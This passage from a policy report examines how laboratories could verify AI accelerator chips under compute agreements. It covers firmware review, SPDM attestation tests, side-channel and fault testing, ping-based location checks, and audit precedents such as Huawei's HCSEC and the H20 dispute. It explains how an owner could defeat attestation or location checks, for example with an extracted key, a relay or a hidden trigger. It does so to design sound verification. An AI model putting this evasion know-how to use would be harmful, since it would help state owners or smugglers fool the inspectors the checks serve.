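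Some parts of a review help detect hidden functions. The auditor can compare the list of sensitive functions in scope 1 with what the maker has declared, and an undeclared remote command would stand out. Reviewers also look for passwords and keys written into the code. With a reproducible build, the auditor can rule out a function that someone added to the binary but not to the source. These checks can still miss a function hidden in ordinary-looking source code, or one that depends on an undocumented hardware feature.

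Reviewers are more likely to find these in smaller firmware. A resource manager that handles many hundreds of command types has many places to hide something. The separate security processor that Petrie and Aarne propose could run a much smaller program that seldom changes. Two rival laboratories could each account for every line, build the program themselves and confirm that their binaries match.

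## Testing how a chip proves its identity, state and location

A laboratory that has reviewed a firmware version still needs to know whether the accelerators in a distant data centre are running it. Attestation is meant to show this without a visit. A laboratory can test whether attestation works properly and how hard it would be for an owner to fake the chip's responses.

NVIDIA's accelerators use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common industry protocol, for this. DMTF, an association that writes standards for managing computers, published version 1.4.0 in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). The SPDM specifications became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). The switches that connect NVIDIA's GPUs also use SPDM, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM*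 manual page, so a laboratory could reuse much of its test equipment on the rest of a rack.

### One attestation, step by step

The exchange starts when the verifier's software asks which protocol versions, functions and cryptographic algorithms the chip supports, and the two sides agree on a common set. The chip's replies are unsigned, so someone who controls the connection could alter them to force a weaker algorithm. But the chip's later signature also covers these messages, and it will not match if anyone has changed them.

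The verifier then requests the chip's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, who can use the matching private key to sign the next certificate in the chain. Gu and colleagues found five certificates on the H100, from NVIDIA's root certificate to the one for the key that signs attestations. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver on the host computer supplies the rest. Because the host may be hostile, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

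A valid certificate chain proves that NVIDIA certified the chip's identity key and that this key was used to certify the attestation key. Relying on the chain means assuming that NVIDIA issued such certificates only to genuine chips and that nobody has stolen its signing keys. The chain alone does not prove that the verifier is communicating with the right chip, because anyone can copy a certificate.

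In the challenge, the verifier sends a random 32-byte number, and the chip signs it together with the earlier messages. A recording of an old answer won't work, because it contains a different number. A correct signature proves that something with the private key has just taken part in the exchange. To conclude that this was the chip, the verifier has to assume that the key exists nowhere else, since a contractor who kept a copy could pass the challenge with an ordinary computer. DMTF's specification doesn't cover how keys are created and loaded, though it strongly recommends a unique key for each device.

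Next, the verifier requests the measurements, which are records of the chip's firmware and settings, usually hashes. It can send another random number with the request, which the chip signs together with the measurements. The H100's report contains 64 measurements. A correct signature proves that the holder of the key signed these values. The verifier still has to assume that the code that made the measurements was sound, which depends on the boot chain.

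The measurements may also be old. Some devices can't take new ones on request, so the verifier has to restart them. A new random number therefore proves that the signature is recent, but the signed measurement may date from the last restart. If someone has since exploited a flaw to take control of the running firmware, the reported hash will still match the original file.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. For the H100, it reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and checks each record against the permitted values. A full match shows that the chip reported firmware and settings that NVIDIA approves. For a match to show that the chip runs the firmware a laboratory reviewed, the laboratory has to supply reference values from its own reproducible build.

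This arrangement leaves both parties to an agreement dependent on NVIDIA's servers. The verifier must query them to check which certificates are still valid, and the prover may fear that NVIDIA or the US government could revoke the certificates of compliant chips. The parties could keep copies of the reference files and agree on who may revoke a certificate and on what grounds.

### A test programme

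A laboratory should test both the chip and the verifier's software, because a valid response from the chip proves little if the software would also accept an invalid one. The table lists a basic set of tests.

| Test | Correct result | Equipment | Help from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Replies follow the specification | Host computer, open test software | None for standard functions |
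| Malformed or out-of-order messages | An error or no reply, and no lasting effect | The same, plus a generator of faulty messages | Source code, to explain a failure |
| Replayed answers | Verifier rejects an old answer | Software that records and resends messages | None |
| Expired or revoked certificates | Verifier rejects the chip | Isolated network, adjustable clock | A test chip with a revoked certificate |
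| Old firmware | Chip refuses it or reports it truthfully | Spare chips | Earlier signed releases |
| Debug modes | Report reveals current and past debugging | Debugging hardware | Unlocked test chips |
| Traffic on the bus | No exposed secrets or unprotected commands | Modified drivers or a bus analyser | Message formats |

Free software covers much of the first two rows. DMTF's *SPDM Responder Validator* (2022) has almost 80 default test cases, about half of which involve a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong protocol version or a request sent too early. For example, if the verifier sends a challenge request before the two sides have agreed on algorithms, the chip should return an error. In one of SANBlaze's commercial test scripts, the tester negotiates algorithms twice with different choices, and the chip must return an error or ignore the second request.

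The validator has large gaps. It fails a device only for breaking a mandatory rule, and its documentation refers to SPDM versions up to 1.2.1. It leaves out exchanges that the device starts and vendor-defined messages, which makers can add for their own purposes. A maker could hide a command in a vendor-defined message, so the laboratory needs a full list of these messages and should check it against the source code.

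The validator also relies on libspdm, a shared code library whose main contributors include Intel, NVIDIA and Arm, according to Intel slides (2022). libspdm can be built into NVIDIA's Linux driver too. If a chip and its tester use the same library, a mistake in it could affect both and go unnoticed. A laboratory should therefore write at least some of its tests from the specification alone.

Software that generates thousands of random variations on valid messages can find errors that a fixed list of test messages would miss. After each variation, the tester should confirm that the chip still answers a normal challenge correctly. An error that leaves the chip running in a faulty state is more serious than a crash, because the chip could then sign something false.

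Certificate tests mostly check the verifier. The tester can move the verifier's clock forward to see whether it rejects an expired certificate, but only the maker can revoke a real certificate. The tester should also cut the connection to the revocation server. An owner who controls the data centre's network could do the same, so the verifier must treat a missing reply as a failure.

The verifier's software must also send its requests in the right order. SPDM lets it request measurements before the challenge, but *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) points out that the specification discourages this. The measurement request clears the record of earlier messages, so the challenge signature no longer covers them.

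The specification lets a chip report whether debugging is active, whether it has been active since the last restart, and whether, since the chip left manufacturing, anyone has ever used a debug mode that exposes or changes critical firmware. An inspector could use that last record to detect tampering from years earlier, but chips don't have to support it. The laboratory also needs an unlocked specimen to confirm that the record survives a restart.

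To test old firmware, the laboratory should keep some chips on each release, since updates can block downgrades. If a chip accepts old firmware, its report must show the old version, and the verifier must reject the report if that version has known flaws.

Bus tests can find leaks even where the encryption works. Without using a bus analyser, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between an H100's control processor and its driver and found no exposed data. But large transfers took noticeably longer, so an operator might be able to infer their size. The researchers suggested that NVIDIA make every transfer take the same time or add random delays.

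### Why passing cannot exclude a secret trigger

A chip could pass all these tests and still contain a trigger that makes it report false measurements. The trigger could be one particular value in the eight-byte field that each SPDM challenge has for extra information, which the verifier normally fills with zeros. That field has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 585 million years to try them all. The trigger could also be a value of the challenge's random number, which is four times as long, or depend on a sequence of messages, the date or the chip's temperature.

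The laboratory has to examine the code and circuits that handle the messages to look for a trigger. The parties can also make a trigger harder to deliver by placing a simple device between the chip and the outside world to set unused message fields to zero and block unknown message types. An owner inside the data centre could still send the trigger directly unless inspectors controlled every connection to the chip.

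A weakness in the random number generator would be just as hard to detect from outside. The generator that Becker and colleagues sabotaged passed standard statistical tests. If such a generator made a chip's private key, the saboteur might be able to guess it. Every later signature would still be valid, so testing the protocol would not reveal the problem.

### Resistance to physical attack

All the tests above assume that the private key stays inside the chip. An owner with workshop equipment may try to extract the key or disturb the circuits that protect it, so a laboratory has to measure how well the chip resists both attacks.

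One set of measurements concerns leakage through side channels. Power use and emissions vary slightly with the data a chip handles, so enough recordings may reveal a key. A laboratory can look for leakage without trying to recover the key. It records the chip many times as it processes one fixed input, then many times with random inputs, and compares the averages at each moment:

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

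Here m is the average of each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of recordings. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. If the two sets are the same size and equally noisy, and their averages differ by d, the laboratory needs about 2 × (4.5 × s ÷ d)² recordings in each set. If d is 1% of the noise, that is 405,000 recordings per set. A protection that cuts the difference to a tenth raises this to 40.5 million. The test shows that the data affects the signal, but the laboratory still has to judge whether anyone could get a key from it.

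Fault tests measure how the chip responds to brief disturbances, for example in its power supply. The chip may carry on normally, restart, raise an alarm or make an error, and the dangerous errors are those that cause it to skip a security check. If 10,000 disturbances at one setting produce no such error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate at that setting is below about 0.03%. At a rate of 0.03%, an attacker making one attempt a second would still succeed about once an hour. Other settings may work better for the attacker, so a laboratory tries many and reports the range it covered.

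The laboratory also examines each place where a key is stored or used, including fuses, memory and debugging connections. It should check whether extracting one chip's key would expose other chips. Extracting a key from one H100 should not expose others, because each chip has its own key.

Evaluators usually rate an attack by the effort it takes, assigning points for the time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of specimens required. They often score the first success separately from a repetition. Ratings made for commercial products need adjusting when the attacker is a state that owns the chips. Such a state can ruin many specimens with little loss, keep a small expert team on the problem for years, and, if its own industry designed the chip, already has the design documents. The effort of repeating the attack probably matters most, because it determines how many chips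 the state could alter.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

The H100's confidential-computing mode works only with a server processor that has a similar mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These modes encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the server's operator cannot read it. Gu and colleagues point out that if an attacker compromises this virtual machine, the GPU's protection effectively fails too.

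*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two physical attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both used hardware inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. The processor is designed to encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result until the key changes, and both attacks exploited the information this repetition reveals. Fixing this requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, so a software update cannot remove the cause from servers already in use.

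*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail researchers obtained an Intel key used to certify attestations. Someone with such a key can vouch for a protected machine that does not exist. The researchers also used stolen server keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing without opening the GPU, so that AI workloads could run without the protection their owners expected.

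*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan, makes its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could sign a report saying that a machine runs up-to-date firmware when it runs something else. The result shows that flaws in the surrounding firmware and circuits can expose a secret stored in fuses, though it does not show that NVIDIA's chips have the same weakness.

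The makers had not promised to protect against many of these attacks. Intel and AMD told the Battering RAM team that physical attacks on memory were out of scope for their current products, and the H100's threat model excludes probing inside the package. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of the memory attacks, and that such attacks generally require less of an attacker than inducing faults. No finding here shows that anyone has extracted an attestation key from an H100.

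Newer GPUs encrypt more of their connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between GPUs and on the link to the server. It also describes a combined check of the server's and the GPU's attestations, but that check still relies on the server's key. Some proposals for using attestation in AI oversight also depend on trusted hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of AI models and their training, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and excludes memory-bus attacks and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model.

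These exclusions are reasonable for a customer who rents computing from a reputable cloud company. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack because the attacker has to install hardware on the machine. But under an agreement on AI computing, the guards work for the prover. A verifier can count on physical security only if its own inspectors, seals or cameras are there. It should treat a server's attestation as weak evidence until the hardware changes.

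### Checking where a chip is

A location check is another protocol that depends on the chip's key. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark measures the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, this sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed × (round trip − chip's reply time) ÷ 2

The table assumes that the chip replies instantly. It gives one limit for light in a vacuum and another for light in optical fibre, which travels about a third more slowly.

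| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 45 km | 30 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

The fibre limit is tighter but less secure, because an owner could use a radio link, whose signals travel through air at almost the speed of light.

An owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. Adding nine milliseconds to a one-millisecond round trip raises the maximum distance through fibre from 100 km to 1,000 km. The chip is still within that distance, but the result may no longer show which country it is in. Congestion and indirect cable routes also add delay, so a late answer means only that the location is unverified. The landmark should repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time.

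With several landmarks, each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. Delaying some answers only makes those circles larger. A system that treated each delay as an estimate of the actual distance would be easier to manipulate, since an owner could shift the estimated location by delaying answers by different amounts.

Relaying alone does not help a smuggler either, because it adds delay. Suppose a chip is meant to be at a site 50 km from a landmark but is 2,000 km beyond it, and the smuggler leaves a computer at the site to forward the messages. Through fibre, a reply from a chip at the site would take 0.5 milliseconds, while a relayed reply would take at least 20.5 milliseconds. Even over a perfect radio link, the relayed reply would take almost 14 milliseconds.

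If the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the computer at the approved site can sign the answer itself and return it to the landmark in half a millisecond, and this answer is indistinguishable from the chip's own. A location check therefore shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is, so the check is only as reliable as the chip's resistance to physical attack.

The laboratory also has to measure how long the chip takes to sign. If the landmark allows one millisecond too much for signing, the chip could be 100 km further away through fibre than the result suggests. A smuggler might also hide extra distance by making the chip sign faster than usual. A better design times only a very simple reply, based on a secret agreed just before, and has the chip sign the record afterwards.

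In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead of stored keys. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Large fleets would be a harder test because they offer more chances of a false match. If the chance of two chips having matching fingerprints were one in a million, a smuggler with 100,000 chips would have almost a 10% chance of finding one that matched a given GPU. A laboratory would also have to test whether a computer could imitate the fingerprint.

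Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which nearby machines confirm one another's location. A round trip of one microsecond through fibre means two machines are at most 100 metres apart, so machines in the same hall could detect that one was gone, but not that somebody had moved the whole group.

### CSET's assessment of the methods

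Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that ping checks have been demonstrated on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain.

The most thorough comparison with other methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about it in October. The team judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

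- inspectors visit the chips
- owners mail chips in for inspection
- inspectors look at the chips by video
- software keeps an inventory of the chips
- the chips are located by satellite, network connections or pings

Only visits and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the costs of visits and pings. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports pings within the model, though simulations cannot show how often real smugglers would extract a key. Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a few visits.

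CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back through fibre. This accuracy is enough to distinguish most countries but not two nearby sites on either side of a border. An auditor would therefore need a landmark close to the data centre and a very consistent reply time from the chip.

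A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports mandatory location checks, says that a ping reveals nothing about the models or data on a chip. This protects the owner's privacy, but a ping therefore cannot show whether the owner is complying with limits on training. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location doesn't identify its user either, since a customer in a restricted country can rent a chip that stays in an approved country.

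Inspectors should visit some of the chips that fail the check and a random sample of those that pass. A chip with a stolen key would pass because its answers would arrive on time.

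## What existing audit bodies have achieved

Several governments run or license laboratories that look for weaknesses in equipment made by others. The closest precedent for an accelerator audit is a British centre that examined telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Britain depended on equipment from a maker it did not fully trust, as does a country that buys AI chips from a rival.

### Who paid for the Huawei centre and who supervised it

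BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until the following year, according to *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010.

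Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In January 2013 there were 22 of them, all British nationals with security clearance. The director, a former senior official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, controlled the centre's budget and hiring. GCHQ argued that staff employed by Huawei could influence the company's engineers more than outside contractors could. Huawei's employees could also use its internal defect database, which it rarely opened to outsiders.

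The Intelligence and Security Committee thought these benefits did not outweigh the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves". It also found that the centre had started slowly. Huawei began to release the full code only in March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened, and two of the five operators that used Huawei equipment did not use the centre.

In its response, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the UK government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll, mainly to protect their access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the code to anyone outside the company. An accelerator maker would face the same difficulty with its foundry and the firms that license blocks of the design to it.

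To make up for this, the government gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and set up an Oversight Board, which first met in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

The board relied on two annual checks. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young examined whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the NCSC assessed its technical competence. Ernst & Young never found a major problem, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* shows how a maker can slow an auditor down without refusing its requests. Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine requests for hardware in 2020, and earlier audits had found similar delays. The board judged that the delays did no harm. It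 was more concerned about a contractual matter that had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). It also completed three broader evaluations of how an operator had combined Huawei's products in its network. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

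Recruitment limited how far the centre could grow. New staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months, and worked under escort until they had it. The centre lost many applicants because of this requirement. In 2019 six people resigned, and staffing fell as low as 34.

### Ten years of trying to match code to products

The centre tested whether the source code it read matched the binaries in British networks, a property it called binary equivalence. This is slightly looser than a reproducible build, because the binary built from the source may differ from the one in the network as long as someone can explain the differences.

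By early 2018 one product, used in broadband networks, had passed, but no operator could install that version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. Huawei then supplied more products, and the centre's attempts to validate them exposed faults in how the company built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier work. Some compilers could produce different output from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. In 2010 the NCSC's predecessor had asked Huawei to bring its versions and tools under control. When the centre reported many of these faults in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings.

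The centre's study of two versions of a 4G base station's software shows how poorly the code was controlled. The older version contained 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The same study shows why an auditor should examine binaries as well as source code. Huawei required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory functions. In some places, the source code redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe version. A reviewer who searched for the approved name would have found it and might have missed the unsafe call. In the binary for one exposed circuit board, the centre found that about 11% of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions. The HCSEC Oversight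 Board said some developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. But each match required a special project, because Huawei's normal build process still did not produce matching builds. Britain's four operators were also running five versions of the software on Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each. Huawei said the versions all came from a global product line but gave no evidence, so the centre could not use reviews done in other countries.

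Huawei promised binary equivalence for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened. An accelerator laboratory should therefore ask for a working reproducible build before it reviews source code.

### Limited assurance and the British ban

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* advised the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, its *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, gave "only limited assurance" of this. The board repeated that judgement in its next two reports.

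The finding of limited assurance concerned Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, many of them basic mistakes, and the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report had confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors, but the report does not support such a broad claim. The NCSC's opinion covered only the defects that the centre had found, and the NCSC also warned that the code under review might not be the code running in British networks.

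The centre's work made the networks safer. It usually reported each vulnerability to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei could be the last to get the details, as happened in 2019, so that the British side had time to protect itself. The same year, Huawei fixed a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment but introduced another major one, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported, though the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products.

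These findings did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the NCSC (2020) advised operators to restrict equipment from high-risk vendors, but Huawei could still supply parts of the network. The government did not decide to remove the company from 5G networks entirely until July.

US policy had changed. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions so that suppliers could no longer use American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or around chips made with new and untested tools, and that gaining confidence in the results would be extremely challenging and perhaps impossible. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, also puts the sanctions first among the reasons for Britain's change of course.

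The audits still influenced the decision. The NCSC cited Huawei's poor engineering record as a reason to doubt that the company could redesign its products safely, and the NCSC knew from experience that the centre could not expand fast enough to check them. But the same experts already knew of that record in January, when they recommended restrictions rather than a ban. The Oversight Board had no input into the 2020 decisions.

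The sanctions also nearly stopped the audits. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was under sanctions, so Huawei might have been unable to send it designs and binaries. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that Huawei still owned indirectly but that was not on the US list. A laboratory examining accelerators would handle even more tightly controlled technology, so it would need export permissions from the start.

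The public can no longer follow the centre's work. Total Telecom reports that the government has published no annual reports since 2021, when the minister responsible decided against it, and that nobody outside knows whether the board still writes them.

### Licensed laboratories for smartcards and encryption

The chips in bank cards and passports go through the most demanding security tests in routine commercial use. Most of these tests follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, which lists what the product protects and which attacks it should withstand. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national agency, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the work and issues the certificate. In February 2025 the European Union began to replace its members' separate schemes with a common one, the EUCC,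 whose certificates last up to five years.

The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, as in the Open Compute Project's firmware reviews. As a safeguard, the laboratory can lose its licence. It must meet a general standard for testing laboratories, and the agency supervises its work. At the higher levels, the laboratory sees design documents and source code, visits the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip, and attacks sample chips. Prices are seldom public, but evaluating a new smartcard chip usually takes many months and costs a six-figure sum.

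European laboratories use a points table to rate how much effort each successful attack on a smartcard takes. They add the points for finding the attack to the points for repeating it, and a chip passes at the highest level only if every successful attack scores at least 31.

Suppose an expert needs just under a month, some restricted documents and specialised equipment to find an attack, then repeats it in under a week without the documents.

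| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 6 if under a month, 4 if under a week |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 0 |
| Specimens (fewer than ten) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 12 in this example |

The attack scores 25, below the threshold of 31, so the chip fails at the highest level. Two laboratories can use these scores to compare very different attacks. An agreement on AI computing could adopt the method, but it would need a threshold well above 31 where the attacker is a state.

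Researchers have found serious flaws in certified chips. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library on certified chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on around 750,000 identity cards. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed that another Infineon library leaked information about its keys through electromagnetic emissions, though an attacker needed laboratory equipment and physical access to the device. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.

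If each of those evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95^80, or less than 2%. More likely, the laboratories shared a blind spot, because they use similar methods and often build on the results of earlier evaluations. Sending an accelerator to several laboratories would therefore add less assurance than their number suggests, unless they worked in different ways.

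FIPS 140-3, the current American and Canadian standard for encryption modules, has a narrower scope. Accredited laboratories check whether a module uses approved algorithms correctly, tests itself at startup and meets the physical requirements for one of four levels. The maker again pays the laboratory, and government reviewers make the final decision. The wait for that review alone has at times exceeded a year. Firmware changes can require further validation, so customers who must use a certified version may have to wait for a fix.

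A FIPS certificate is even weaker evidence about hidden functions. For years the approved algorithms included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST dropped in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it. Before then, a module that implemented the generator correctly could pass with the suspected backdoor in place. The required self-tests can also introduce weaknesses. In 2019 the company Yubico recalled certified security keys because data left in memory by these tests made the first random numbers after startup partly predictable.

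These laboratories are nevertheless the best existing source of people and methods for testing an accelerator's resistance to attack. They are used to testing small security circuits, and an accelerator's root of trust is one. They have far less experience with a die of more than 100 billion transistors, and neither scheme requires them to compare a chip with its layout.

### The US military's chip laboratories

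The United States has laboratories that compare chips with their designs, but they publish few of their results. Congress called for a network of such laboratories in the defence authorisation act for 2014, and the Pentagon set up the Joint Federated Assurance Center in 2015. The center links existing military and intelligence laboratories, including those of the Navy at Crane, Indiana, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. A weapons programme with concerns about a component can ask them for help.

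The laboratories analyse software, test the electrical behaviour of chips, and image chips to look for counterfeits and altered circuits. They should have better access than most outsiders, since the military can require suppliers by contract to deliver design files. That helps less with commercial chips, where the military is one customer among many.

The most useful public documents are guides to protecting field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. The guides set three levels of assurance, based on how much damage a compromised chip could do, and list threats and countermeasures for each. A laboratory for accelerators could likewise reserve its most expensive examinations for the chips that could do the most damage if compromised.

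There are no comparable public figures on how many chips the laboratories have opened, at what cost, or how many planted changes they catch in blind tests. Puschner and colleagues' experiment, which detected 37 of 40 changes, is better evidence about detection rates than anything the Pentagon has released. A military buyer has reason to keep such results secret, because they could show an adversary which changes would escape notice. But another government could not rely on findings it had no way to check.

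### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

In the most prominent dispute over an AI chip so far, neither side has published an audit. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator the company sold in China. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting materials, Fortune (2025) reported.

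Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's grounds for the summons. The regulator said that serious security problems had come to light in NVIDIA's chips, that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives similar grounds. Neither account mentions a test of an H20. A proposed law and a remark about what NVIDIA could build are reasons to examine the chip, but they are not evidence that it contains a backdoor.

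In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely, and added that its GPUs should not have such functions. The company did not support the denial with technical evidence that a customer could check.

Less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work. The guidance came just after the United States reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. By late 2026, neither the regulator nor NVIDIA appeared to have published a technical finding settling the original question.

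Chinese laboratories could have looked for evidence without NVIDIA's help. They could have run H20 servers on an isolated network and recorded everything the machines tried to send, checked the boards for undeclared radio parts, and reverse engineered the firmware supplied with the driver. If they had found a message that shut the chip down, they could have published the firmware version and a recording of the test so that any H20 owner could check the result. Finding nothing would have been much weaker evidence, because a function can stay inactive until it receives a secret trigger.

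NVIDIA could have let a laboratory acceptable to both sides read the firmware's source code and rebuild it. The laboratory could then have ruled out a shutdown command in that code, as far as any review can, though not one in the circuits. But NVIDIA controls the key that signs its firmware, so it could add such a command in a later update, or a government could order it to. Chinese customers would also need the right to refuse updates or have each one reviewed first. The US government might have objected to giving a Chinese laboratory code that could reveal exploitable flaws.

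The two sides would also have had to agree on what counts as tracking. Ping-based location checks need no hidden circuit, and they have worked on the H100, a close relative of the H20. An auditor could truthfully report that the H20 had no secret tracking function and that it could support location checks. NVIDIA and the Chinese regulator could then each cite the same report in their own favor.

The official American tests of chips bound for China would not settle the matter either, because they cover only performance.

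### Independence, access and influence

| Case | Independence | Access | Can outsiders repeat the work? | Effect of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Maker pays and employs; government supervises | Source code, equipment, engineers | No, but the NCSC could check it | Repairs, and one argument for the later ban |
| Smartcard and encryption laboratories | Maker pays; government agency supervises | Documents, specimens and often source code | Partly, by testing purchased products | Certificate that many buyers require |
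| US military laboratories | Part of the buyer's government | Depends on the contract | No | Mostly unknown |
| H20 dispute | No known independent auditor | Unknown | Nothing published to repeat | No visible effect |

The Huawei centre produced the harshest public findings of any working laboratory, although it looks the least independent because Huawei paid its staff. The staff answered to a director whom GCHQ trusted, and the NCSC received their results at the same time as Huawei. The board published its conclusions every year. Who pays an auditor may therefore matter less than who appoints the managers, chooses the products and decides what to publish. The weak point was that the government could stop publication at any time.

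The centre also had the best access, but its findings were hard for anyone else to use. China had no reason to accept the judgement of British intelligence officials, and other countries could not be sure that they were running the same software. Common Criteria certificates are more widely accepted. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, though generally only at modest levels of assurance. China is not among them, so it would not automatically accept a European laboratory's certificate, nor would the United States automatically accept a Chinese one.

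Outsiders can confirm a specific flaw much more easily than a clean result. The researchers who found the weaknesses in Infineon's chips had no official standing, but others could test their claims on chips they already owned, and Infineon and its customers had to act. To make a clean result equally convincing, a laboratory would have to let the other side's experts repeat the examination on the same chips with the same files.

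## What a laboratory would need

Laboratories that test smartcard chips in Europe must meet minimum requirements, which an accelerator laboratory could use as a starting point. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets them out in *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023). The document lists nine categories of equipment, from chemical and mechanical tools for preparing samples to lasers for inducing faults.

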